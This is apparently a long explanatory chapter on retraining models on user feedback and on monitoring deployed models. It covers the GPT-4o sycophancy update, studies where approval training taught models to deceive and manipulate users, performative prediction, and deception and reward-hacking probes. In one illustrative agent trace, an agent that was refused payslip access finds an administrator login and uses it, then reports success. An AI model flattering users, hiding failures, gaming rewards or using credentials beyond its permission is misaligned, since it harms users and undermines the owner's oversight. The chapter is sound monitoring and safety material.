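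Experts can also help generate artificial records for underrepresented groups. In *Explanatory Debiasing* (2025), Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues report that this reduced bias without lowering accuracy. For the bank, this would mean asking someone who knows self-employed applicants whether the generated records look realistic.

Data editing is hardest when nobody can describe the fault in terms of columns and ranges. *An Explainable AI User Interface for Facilitating Collaboration* (2023), by Shi, Savur and colleagues at Intel Labs, addresses this problem in a system that guides factory technicians through a task, using separate models to recognise actions, speech and intentions. The interface shows each model's output and uncertainty, as well as where their outputs conflict, and technicians can dispute a prediction in a dialogue.

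Two experienced users tried a simulated version. Both found the display hard to understand, but their comments were useful. One asked why the system detected one item in their hand when they were clearly holding another. They also pointed out that the system recognised only one of several acceptable ways to do the task. An AI researcher labelling the video alone might have marked the others as mistakes. The study was very small and did not retrain any model, so it shows only that such an interface can elicit good corrections.

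### When the expert is wrong

Correcting a model through its explanations depends on people knowing which reasons are right. One nurse in the EXMOS interviews said that specialists in hormonal diseases might consider insulin important for predicting diabetes but nurses wouldn't. Two competent groups could therefore correct the same model in opposite directions. Schramowski and colleagues note that even an expert can't be sure what a valid explanation looks like for a leaf in the early stages of infection.

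Friedrich and colleagues tested their six methods with poor feedback. When annotators marked only part of the shortcut in the digits, Ross's penalty still raised accuracy by 19.6 points, almost as much as with complete marks (19.9). Counterexamples raised it by only 6.7 points instead of 20, because part of the grey square remained in every copy.

Arbitrary marks should have little effect on accuracy. This was roughly true for Ross's penalty and for counterexamples. One other method lost 22 points, and another gained 17.8, nearly the same as its gain from correct marks. An owner using that method might credit the experts for an improvement that didn't depend on what they marked. Retraining once with randomly placed marks would reveal the problem.

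People may be better at this task than the research on dashboards suggests. The software chooses the order of cases in the loop, so a run of good or bad explanations early on might distort later judgements. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025) tested this in a realistic debugging task. Participants gave high-quality feedback and adjusted their agreement with the model according to its performance, and the order of the cases had only a minimal effect.

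Individual mistakes can still damage a model. Some participants in the 2025 health study made the model worse, and the researchers recommend that colleagues approve each change and that the software be able to restore any earlier version. This advice conflicts slightly with one of the design principles Teso and colleagues list, that a system should always honour feedback so users don't give up. The bank could satisfy both by telling the officer whether it used the correction and what changed.

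### Models without a short list of features

A loan officer can review a model's eleven inputs in a minute and mark one of them. Ross and colleagues warned that corrections become difficult when single inputs mean nothing to people, as with a pixel or one of the numbers that represent a word inside a language model. Image researchers avoid this problem by marking whole regions, such as the background. A long text has no equivalent of a background, because a word that is irrelevant in one sentence may determine the meaning of the next.

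Another obstacle is the added computation, since the penalty requires extra derivatives at every training step. One of the six methods that Friedrich and colleagues tested needs second derivatives, which made it slow and unstable even on small networks. They left large pre-trained models to future work.

*Where Not to Learn* (2026) applies the idea to a larger system, an agent that operates a phone by looking at its screen. The method finds the screen regions that most influenced both the agent's written reasoning and its action, then compares those regions with the outline of the button the agent should have used. It calculates the penalty only at intervals during training to save computing time.

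This works because a tap has a correct location that someone can mark with a rectangle. When a chatbot gives a customer the right loan advice for a bad reason, the mistake usually has no location to mark, so the reviewer has to describe it in words. Someone then has to turn that description into new training examples.

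## What goes wrong when models are retrained on feedback

Retraining on feedback improves a model only if the feedback reflects what the owner wants from the model. Users may rate answers that please them higher than answers that help them. Staff may also have acted on the model's predictions and so changed the outcomes the next version learns from. In both cases, the new version can be worse than the old one even though the owner's metrics look better.

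### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI describes what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also included changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

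The combined model did well in offline evaluations and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version and the company compares their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old one. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although its published principles for model behaviour discourage it. OpenAI decided that the positive signals from users outweighed the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

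- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI began the release, and completed it the next day.
- **Sunday 27 April:** After two days of monitoring, it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each chat, to limit the harm.
- **Monday 28 April:** OpenAI began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

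The A/B test was a poor check on this change because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn better ratings. A good result showed that the training had worked, but not that the answers had improved.

OpenAI then changed its launch review. Problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality can now block a release even when the A/B results are good, and testers' impressions count for more. The company also promised to add a test for sycophancy, offer an early trial to users who want to give feedback, and announce even small updates.

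In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift. Its account includes no comparison with a version trained without the ratings, so how much they contributed is unknown.

### How a second reward weakens the first

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a bad business plan. The primary reward gives an honest answer 0.9 and a flattering one 0.5. The reward based on users' ratings gives the honest answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. If the owner gives the ratings a weight of $\lambda$ and the primary reward the rest, the honest answer's lead is

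$$(1-\lambda)(0.9-0.5)+\lambda(0.4-0.9)=0.4-0.9\lambda$$

Without the ratings, the honest answer scores 0.4 higher than the flattering one. Giving the ratings a weight of 0.2 reduces that lead to 0.22, and at weights above 0.44 the flattering answer scores higher.

The damage starts well before that point. This kind of training usually penalises a model for moving far from its original behaviour. Under a standard form of the penalty, a model that started out equally likely to give either answer ends up favouring the honest one by odds of $e^{\text{lead}/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty. If $\tau$ is 0.1, a weight of 0.2 on the ratings raises the share of flattering answers from about 2% to 10%, even though the honest answer still has the higher reward.

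By the same arithmetic, several changes that are harmless alone can be harmful together. If three changes each reduce the lead by 0.15, the honest answer still leads by 0.25 when the owner tests any one of them alone, but it trails by 0.05 when all three are applied. The owner therefore has to test the changes together and check for the behaviour that the primary reward was suppressing.

### Training on simulated approval

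Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied approval training in isolation, using four settings. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate its answers. After each round of chats, they trained the model on the answers with especially good or bad ratings, and repeated this until the ratings stopped improving.

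| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the user |
| Booking a ticket | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky action | A pleasant experience after the user took the risk | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

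The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

In a second experiment on the therapy-style chats, only some of the simulated users rewarded harmful answers. Even when these users made up 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and gave harmful answers only to them. An owner would have trouble finding this by reviewing random answers. If such chats make up 1% of all traffic and 2% of those users are vulnerable, one answer in 5,000 is affected, and a random sample of 300 has about a 6% chance of including one.

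Standard tests did not reveal the problem either. Scores on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often barely changed after training, and they didn't change at all when only 2% of users were vulnerable. Mixing in safety data improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples. An owner who relied on the benchmarks would have thought the safety data had worked.

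Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking task it changed the form of the deception. The model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead raised doubts about the trip, for example by mentioning the weather. The filter was much less likely to catch that.

The study's main weakness is that the researchers designed the users to reward harm, so it shows what training does with such ratings but not how many real users would give them. Some evidence from real people is consistent with its results. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people who rated their answers to factual and coding questions. Feedback from paid raters is somewhat safer than feedback from users, because the model usually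 has no information about the person who will rate it and can't tailor its answers to that person's weaknesses.

Later work shows that users' approval can be misleading even when the users are not vulnerable. In Kongsilp's 2026 simulations, customers sincerely thanked an agent for changes it had failed to make, and the agent got worse as it learned from their thanks.

### Outcomes that the model's own use has changed

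Retraining on recorded outcomes can go wrong even though flattery can't influence an outcome such as a patient's recovery the way it can influence a rating. A useful model changes outcomes, and the log doesn't show what would have happened without it.

Suppose a hospital model scores 1,000 patients and flags 100 of them. Without extra treatment, 100 of the 1,000 would deteriorate, including 80 of those flagged. Staff treat every flagged patient, which prevents 60 of the 80 from deteriorating.

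| | Without treatment | In the log |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 20 of 900 | 20 of 900 |
| Precision (share of flagged patients who deteriorate) | 80% | 20% |
| Recall (share of deteriorating patients whom the model flagged) | 80% | 50% |

The performance panel would make an excellent model look as if it were failing, and more effective treatment would make it look worse. A chart that attributes the model's errors to its inputs would also be wrong. With a baseline score of 0.10 and a score of 0.80 for flagged patients, the inputs reduce the average squared error by 0.49 if nobody receives treatment, but increase it by 0.35 in the logged data, where flagged patients were treated. An analyst would probably suspect a broken feed or concept drift in the inputs that indicate danger.

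A version retrained on the log would estimate a 20% risk for patients with these danger signs. If the hospital flags patients with a risk of 50% or more, the new version flags none of them. Staff no longer give the extra treatment, and 100 patients deteriorate instead of 40. The log from that period again shows an 80% risk, so the next version retrained on it flags these patients again.

A more effective treatment would distort the data even more. If it prevented 79 of the 80 events, only 1% of flagged patients would deteriorate, compared with 2.2% of the others. The next version of the model would learn that the danger signs are protective, as the pneumonia model did with asthma.

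Counting treatment itself as an event doesn't solve the problem. All 100 flagged patients would count as correct predictions, so precision would be 100% no matter which patients the model flagged.

### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues developed a general theory of such cases in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. Their first example is a bank that charges a higher interest rate to an applicant with a high predicted risk of default. The higher payments make default more likely, so the prediction helps fulfil itself. The hospital's predictions have the opposite effect, because they lead to treatment that prevents the predicted event.

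In ordinary machine learning, the data come from a fixed distribution. Here the distribution depends on the model. Let $\theta$ be the model's parameters, $D(\theta)$ the distribution of cases and outcomes after the owner releases that model, and $\ell(z;\theta)$ the loss on case $z$. Retraining finds the model that would have done best on the data produced under the previous one:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

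A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model:

$$\theta_S=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_S)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly the data distribution changes with the model. The Wasserstein distance between the distributions that two models produce is at most $\varepsilon$ times the distance between the models. The minimum curvature of the loss is $\gamma$, so a high value means the loss rises steeply on either side of the best model. The number $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, which is less than 1 when the condition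 holds.

The hospital's cutoff violates the condition. A tiny change in the score around 50% decides whether the whole group receives treatment, so no finite $\varepsilon$ is large enough. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example, in which the outcome is 0 if the model's prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise. Retraining then makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

Now suppose that the share of the 100 high-risk patients whom staff treat equals the patients' score. With a score of $\theta$, the share who deteriorate is $0.8-0.6\theta$, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.6. For squared error, $\gamma/\beta$ is 1, and retraining converges.

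| Version | Score | Patients treated | Patients who deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 80 | 32 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 32 | 61 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 61 | 44 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 44 | 54 |
| Stable | 0.50 | 50 | 50 |

The score comes within 0.01 of its final value after seven retrainings, which take three and a half years if the hospital retrains every six months. During that time, the scores of similar patients rise and fall, although nothing about the patients has changed.

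### Why a stable model may not be a good one

The stable hospital model looks perfect on a dashboard. It predicts that half of the high-risk patients will deteriorate, and half do. It shows no drift, and retraining doesn't change it. But 50 patients deteriorate, compared with 32 under the first version and 20 if staff treated everyone in the group. The first version's predictions turned out to be wrong, but they helped more patients because they led to more treatment.

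A stable model is also not always the most accurate one. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish it from the performatively optimal model, which has the lowest loss on the data it produces. They illustrate the difference with a biased coin, an example that can also be applied to loans. Suppose 70% of high-risk borrowers and 30% of low-risk borrowers would default under a neutral interest rate. The bank adjusts each group's interest rate to its score, which moves the group's default rate by a fifth of the distance between the score and 50%.

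| Model | Score for high-risk borrowers | Their default rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The optimal model exaggerates the risk of default. The resulting higher interest rates push more high-risk borrowers into default, which makes their behaviour easier to predict, so the model makes fewer errors. Neither model accounts for whether the bank should cause those defaults. In the hospital example, the stable model is also the optimal one, and it still leaves 30 preventable events. To reduce them, the hospital has to choose a treatment policy by its effect on patients, not by the accuracy of the scores.

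Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when the data respond only weakly to changes in the model. The distance between the models is at most $2L_z\varepsilon/\gamma$, where $L_z$ limits how quickly the loss changes with the data. This bound does not measure harm to patients or borrowers.

They also used the records of 18,357 people to simulate a lender whose applicants adjust their data to get better scores. Applicants could change three of the ten inputs, including their number of open credit lines, but the changes had no effect on who repaid. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants could change their data only a little, and failed to settle when they could change it a lot. A variant that updates the model by one small step at a time also settled in the milder cases, even though none of them met the condition under which the theorem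 guarantees that it will.

Owners of most deployed models can't rely on the guarantee. It disappears if any one of the assumptions fails, according to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026). A neural network's loss usually has no minimum curvature as a function of its weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore treats the data as depending on the model's predictions instead of its parameters. This is also more realistic, since patients' outcomes depend on their scores rather than the weights behind them. The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, so it leaves out outside causes of drift, such as a rise in energy prices.

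Owners can make retraining steadier by keeping old data. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that training on data from earlier versions as well as the current one converges for a broader class of problems, and reports faster convergence in experiments. If the hospital trained its second version on equal parts of the pre-release records and the new log, the score would be 0.56 instead of 0.32. If it kept retraining this way with all the logs, the final score would still be 0.50, so the hospital would reach the same bad result sooner.

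### Held-out cases

The most direct way to measure the hospital model is to withhold its alerts for a random sample of flagged patients and see how many deteriorate. If staff don't see the alerts for 10 of the 100 flagged patients, about 8 of those 10 deteriorate instead of 2, and the estimate still has a large margin of error, about 25 percentage points. A hospital that knows the treatment works could hardly justify this.

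A silent trial before release is more defensible. The software scores patients, but staff don't see the scores and provide their usual care. This gives outcomes that the model hasn't influenced, but it delays the benefits, and the data become outdated as patients and treatments change. After release, the hospital should at least record who received treatment and why. Analysts can then try to estimate what would have happened without treatment, but only if some similar patients went untreated, which won't be the case if staff treat every flagged patient.

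A bank can hold out cases more easily, because its mistakes mostly cost money. It could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally reject. If it lends to 100 of them and 30 default, it loses money on those loans but learns that the other 70 applicants would have repaid. Defaulting also leaves borrowers in debt and damages their credit records, so the bank should keep the loans small.

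For a chatbot, the held-out cases are conversations that the owner never trains on and judges by something other than users' approval. They should probably resemble the training conversations, including those with vulnerable users, because general benchmarks missed the targeted harm in the experiments on simulated approval.

### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, the owner gives the new version to, for example, 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone, and stops if something goes wrong. This limits how many people a bad version can reach, but it also delays a good one. It works only if the owner measures the right thing at each stage. OpenAI had already tried its update on a small group of users, and went ahead partly because they liked it.

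Small trials also miss effects that appear only at full scale. Perdomo and colleagues mention that traffic predictions influence traffic. If 1% of drivers follow a new model to a quiet side street, the street stays quiet and the prediction is correct, but if all of them do, the street fills up. A one-month trial of the loan model is too short, because it shows how the scores and approvals change but not who defaults over the next two years.

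Rollback means restoring the previous version of a model. The owner has to keep that version and the software that prepares its inputs in working order, and agree in advance on who can order a rollback. Even then, the bad version stays in use for a while. OpenAI's full rollback took about a day, which is why the faster change to the system prompt was useful.

Restoring the old model doesn't remove the bad version's effects from the data. The log still contains ratings of sycophantic answers, or the outcomes of patients a faulty model failed to flag. If each record includes the model version, the owner can leave the bad version's records out of the next training set, but this doesn't undo decisions already made, such as a bank's loans.

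### Planned changes to medical models

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure for agreeing on safeguards before a model changes. A significant change to a medical device normally requires a new application. With a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes future changes in the original application, and can later make them without applying again. The current text is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which dates from August 2025. It recommends that a plan contain three parts:

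- a description of the planned changes
- the methods for developing, testing and releasing them
- an assessment of their impact

FDA staff explained the details in a webinar on the previous version of the text, FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025). The plan is optional. For each change, it should describe how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain and evaluate the model, and release the update, with acceptance criteria set in advance. It can include automatic updates, but the staff suggested setting clear limits on them. They also recommended including only a few specific changes and telling users about each change the manufacturer makes.

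One of their examples is an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its plan allows retraining to make the system faster, provided that sensitivity and specificity stay above fixed levels. A version that is 20% faster and equally accurate needs no new application, but one for a different dose of the imaging drug does, because the plan doesn't mention that change. The fixed levels prevent the manufacturer from trading accuracy for speed. OpenAI made this kind of trade by accident when it had no limit on sycophancy.

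This approach limits flexibility. If a manufacturer discovers an unexpected fault, its plan may not cover the repair. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the August guidance sets out when a change still requires a new application. Other countries may adopt similar plans. According to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, an international forum of medical device regulators has finalised a document on how to do so.

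The rules for generative models are less settled. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate medical devices that use generative AI and how to monitor them after release. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year include drafting guidance on such devices and finalising a January 2025 draft on managing AI devices throughout their use.

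A worse model can meet the acceptance criteria if the deployed model has influenced the outcomes in the test data. Suppose the hospital model's plan allows an update if the predicted risks match the outcomes in the latest log. The retrained version, which gives the high-risk patients a score of 20%, would pass, and the original version, which gives them 80%, would fail. The plan should therefore require test cases whose outcomes the model hasn't influenced, such as those from a silent trial, and specify how the manufacturer will collect new cases when the old ones are out of date.

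## Monitoring language models and agents

The loan and hospital models each take a fixed list of inputs and return one number. A language model takes text of varying length and writes more text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An agent is a language model that can also act through software tools, for example by searching a database or submitting a form. It may take hundreds of steps without a person checking any of them.

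Suppose the bank gives its loan officers an agent that gathers an applicant's documents, checks the income and drafts a recommendation. The owner would learn little about this agent from the five panels of the loan model's dashboard, and the attribution panel would be the hardest to adapt.

### Why feature importance transfers poorly

The loan model's attribution chart works because "income" means the same thing for every applicant, so the software can average that column's attributions over a month and compare the result with the reference data. Free text has no such columns. The twentieth token may be a surname in one conversation and "not" in the next, so its average attribution is meaningless. Averaging by word is little better, because the effect of "not" depends on the rest of the sentence.

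SHAP values are also hard to apply to a language model's output, because they divide a single number among the inputs, while an answer of 300 tokens is a series of 300 predictions. With a prompt of 2,000 tokens, a full set of attributions would contain 600,000 scores. The analyst could instead explain one number, such as the probability of the word "approve", but would have to know in advance which word mattered. A method that samples 1,000 subsets of the prompt would also have to run the language model at least 1,000 times per explanation, mostly on broken sentences.

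An attribution for an agent's decision may be accurate and still lead the analyst to the wrong step. Suppose the agent recommends rejecting an applicant because of a large debt. The attribution highlights the debt figure in the agent's notes, but the error occurred thirty steps earlier, when the agent opened another applicant's file by mistake and noted that person's debt.

Attributions can still help with a single answer, such as by checking which paragraph of a document affected it. For routine monitoring, vendors have moved to other measures. AWS, for example, suggests monitoring language models in production with software that uses another language model to score the answers for safety, relevance, fluency, coherence and compliance with guidelines.

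Four kinds of panel commonly take the place of the attribution chart.

| Panel | What goes in | What comes out | How the owner can validate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces | Every step of a task | A timeline, with counts of errors and costs | Compare it with independent logs |
| Judge scores | An answer or trace, and scoring instructions | A score and a written reason | Have people score the same cases |
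| Usage summaries | Many conversations | Topics and their shares | Run it on conversations with known topics |
| Internal readings | Numbers from inside the model | A score or a description in words | Test it on cases with known behaviour |

The evidence behind these panels is thin. Naveed and colleagues found that most of what is known about monitoring generative AI comes from vendors and other non-academic sources. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, the UK government's AI testing body, notes that many of the techniques are new and that researchers know little about how well they work.

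### Step-by-step traces

For an agent, a trace lists every step in order, including the text the model received, what it wrote, the tools it used and their replies. The final answer alone can hide loops, invalid tool calls, unfinished work or a correct result that the agent reached by an unsafe route, as Naveed and colleagues point out. A trace from the bank's agent might look like this:

| Step | Action | Result |
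|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the applicant's file | Success |
| 2 | Request payslips from the payroll service | Refused, no permission |
| 3 | Search a shared folder for "password" | Finds an administrator's login |
| 4 | Request the payslips with that login | Success |
| 5 | Report that the income is correct | Correct |

An owner who saw only the last step would count this as a success. Dashboards usually reduce traces to totals, such as the share of tasks completed, the steps per task and the number of failed tool calls. Some tool calls always fail, so the failure in step 2 would only add one to that total. A more useful chart would count the tasks in which the agent was refused a record and then accessed it.

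The owner can check the traces against logs that the agent's software doesn't write. If the payroll service recorded two requests and the trace contains one, the trace is incomplete.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and the trace includes this text. Reading it is often the quickest way to find out why an agent took a step, but the model may also do a lot of computation that it never writes down. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has found that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Even complete traces may therefore become less informative as models improve.

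### A second model as judge

Nobody can read every trace, so owners have a second language model, called the judge, score them. The judge receives the answer or trace and a set of scoring instructions, called a rubric, and returns a score, usually with a short reason. In its rubric, the bank might tell the judge to check whether the agent used only the access it had, and whether every figure in the recommendation appears in the applicant's documents.

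The standard check on a language model that judges answers is to have people score some of the same answers. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues asked GPT-4 and human experts which of two answers was better. When both judges gave a clear preference, GPT-4 and humans agreed in 85% of cases, while two humans agreed in 81%. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%.

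GPT-4 could therefore replace one expert about as well as another expert could. But when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases. Current judges are probably more consistent, but owners can easily run each comparison in both orders and discard verdicts that change.

A judge can agree with people on most everyday answers and still miss many rare failures. Suppose people review 1,000 of the agent's recommendations and find 20 bad ones. The judge flags 25, of which 10 are among the 20. The judge and the people agree on 97.5% of the cases, yet the judge misses half of the bad recommendations, and 15 of its 25 flags are wrong. A judge that approved everything would agree with the people 98% of the time. The dashboard should show the judge's recall and precision for failures next to its score.

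Agreement can also be much lower on harder tasks, as it was for the automated judge in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' study of users' complaints. An automated judge checks only for the faults in its rubric. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it released its flattering GPT-4o update, so a judge using a rubric with the same gap could have approved the update.

The judge is also a deployed model that can change. If its supplier updates it in March and the agent's average score falls from 4.3 to 4.0, the agent may be as good as before. The owner should keep a few hundred answers with human scores, rerun the judge on them after every update, and chart the result separately.

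### Summaries of usage

A judge answers questions that the owner has already thought of. A usage summary can show the owner what people are doing with the model in the first place. Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues describe in *Clio* (2024), produces such summaries without requiring staff to read the conversations. It works in four steps:

1. A language model extracts attributes from each conversation, such as its topic and language, and leaves out private details.
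2. Software groups conversations with similar descriptions.
3. The language model writes a title and a summary for each group.
4. It arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so that an analyst can start with "software development" and move down to narrower topics.

To protect privacy, Clio drops groups below a minimum size, and a language model checks the remaining summaries for identifying details. The owner gets a map of topics with the share of conversations in each. For example, web and mobile app development accounted for more than 10% of a million Claude conversations.

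Tamkin and colleagues validated Clio on about 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. It reconstructed the distribution of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations are messier and often cover several topics, so Clio is probably less accurate on them.

Anthropic has also used Clio to check its safety classifiers. It compared Clio's groups of conversations with the classifiers' flags and found harmless groups that were often flagged, including questions about combat statistics in Dungeons & Dragons. It also found harmful requests that the classifiers had missed when users asked for a translation. Summaries are useful here because the mistakes formed patterns that would be hard to see one conversation at a time.

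Anthropic acknowledges that Clio can misclassify conversations, and for this reason did not let its results trigger automatic enforcement. Clio can also miss scattered misuse because of its minimum group size. If a million conversations include 100 harmful ones from a single spam campaign, their similar wording may put them in a separate group. But 100 harmful conversations spread over 50 topics would leave only two per topic, and these would be grouped with ordinary conversations about subjects such as tax returns and chemistry homework. Clio can therefore reveal new kinds of common use and coordinated misuse, but an owner can't conclude from a map showing no misuse that nobody is misusing the model.

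### Linear probes

Traces, judges and usage summaries all work with text. Internal readings use the model's activations, the numbers that it computes between receiving the text and producing the next token. The simplest tool for this is a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that the software compares with a threshold. If $h_1,\dots,h_d$ are the activations at one layer of the model, the probe raises an alarm when

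$$w_1h_1+w_2h_2+\dots+w_dh_d>t$$

Suppose a layer has only three activations, the probe's weights are 1.0, 2.0 and 0.4, and the threshold is 0.7. If the activations for one answer are 0.8, −0.2 and 1.5, the weighted sum is 0.8 − 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0, and the probe raises an alarm. If the activations for another answer are 0.1, 0.3 and −0.5, the sum is 0.5, and the probe raises no alarm. A real layer has thousands of activations for each token, but calculating the sum still takes almost no computation compared with running the model.

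The weights come from labelled examples. The owner might collect 1,000 honest answers and 1,000 deceptive ones, record the activations for each, and fit a logistic regression that separates the two sets. The owner then tests the probe on new examples, preferably from other topics. If all the deceptive training examples were about money, the probe may have learned to detect talk about money instead of deception, the same kind of shortcut as the agar behind the infected leaves.

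*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, describes probes trained on simple examples of honest and deceptive behaviour and tested on more realistic cases, such as a model hiding its insider trading. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chats, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. The researchers considered the results promising but not good enough for a robust defence.

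More recent probes target agents. Goodfire, a company that sells tools for inspecting models, studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies this behaviour and presents probes designed to detect it while the model is running. The word "know" in the title overstates what a probe can show. A difference in activations when a model cheats is enough for an alarm, but it doesn't show that the model has anything like a belief about cheating.

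An analyst can't tell what set off a probe for a broad label such as "cybercrime". SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026) describes GAVEL, a research project that breaks such labels into smaller elements like "create content" and "personal information". Security staff can then combine the elements into readable rules, for example to detect phishing. Because the rules apply to activations instead of words, they don't depend on the language of the request.

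### Translating activations into text

A probe tests for one property that the owner chose in advance. Other tools are meant to describe the activations in words, so that an analyst can notice something unexpected.

The Jacobian lens lists words for the concepts that a model represents at an intermediate layer. If someone asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model may represent "Texas" before answering "Austin", without ever writing "Texas". The lens uses Jacobians, which are tables of how much each later value changes when an earlier one changes slightly. It averages these tables over many positions in many texts to get one fixed conversion from activations to words. Some positions add mostly noise, so Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that groups similar activations, computes a separate average for each group and largely discards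 the groups that give poor results. This version recovered the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably in their tests, though they present the work as preliminary.

Anthropic has also trained Claude to describe its own activations in sentences, using a method called natural language autoencoders. An autoencoder pairs a network that compresses its input with one that tries to rebuild the input from the compressed version. Here the compressed version is readable text. If the second network can closely rebuild the activations from the description alone, the description must contain much of the information in them.

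That check is useful, but it can miss a false detail that has little effect on the reconstruction. Because descriptions are fluent even when they are false, an analyst who reads "the model suspects that the file is fake" can't tell from the sentence whether it is accurate. A stronger test uses cases where the researchers know what the model has been trained to do or hide, and checks whether analysts who have the descriptions find it more often than analysts who don't.

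Anthropic's interpretability team once aimed mainly for a complete account of the mechanisms inside its models, but now prioritises work that can improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. For now, an owner should read the trace when such a tool raises an alarm, but shouldn't take the absence of an alarm as evidence that the trace is fine.

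### Rare harms and false alarms

Even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms when the behaviour it is meant to detect is rare. Suppose 100 of a million conversations are harmful. A monitor with 99% recall catches 99 of them. If it also flags 0.1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, it raises about 1,000 false alarms. Reviewers then receive about 1,100 alarms, of which only 9% are correct.

In general, if $\pi$ is the share of harmful conversations, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are true is

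$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

When harm is this rare, reducing false alarms matters far more than raising recall from 99% to 100%, which would catch one more conversation.

| False alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 99 | 100 | 50% |

The first row uses the false alarm rate at which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probe, so a probe whose results look excellent in a paper could still produce more false alarms than a review team can handle.

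Rates as low as 100 in a million are realistic. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on its Claude Mythos Preview model, reports that automated monitoring found the model working around restrictions in less than 0.01% of its responses, or fewer than 100 in a million. It found clearly dishonest behaviour in less than 0.0002%, or fewer than two in a million. At two in a million, the monitor in the example would raise about 500 false alarms for each true one. Because the reported rates come from automated monitoring, they exclude any cases it missed.

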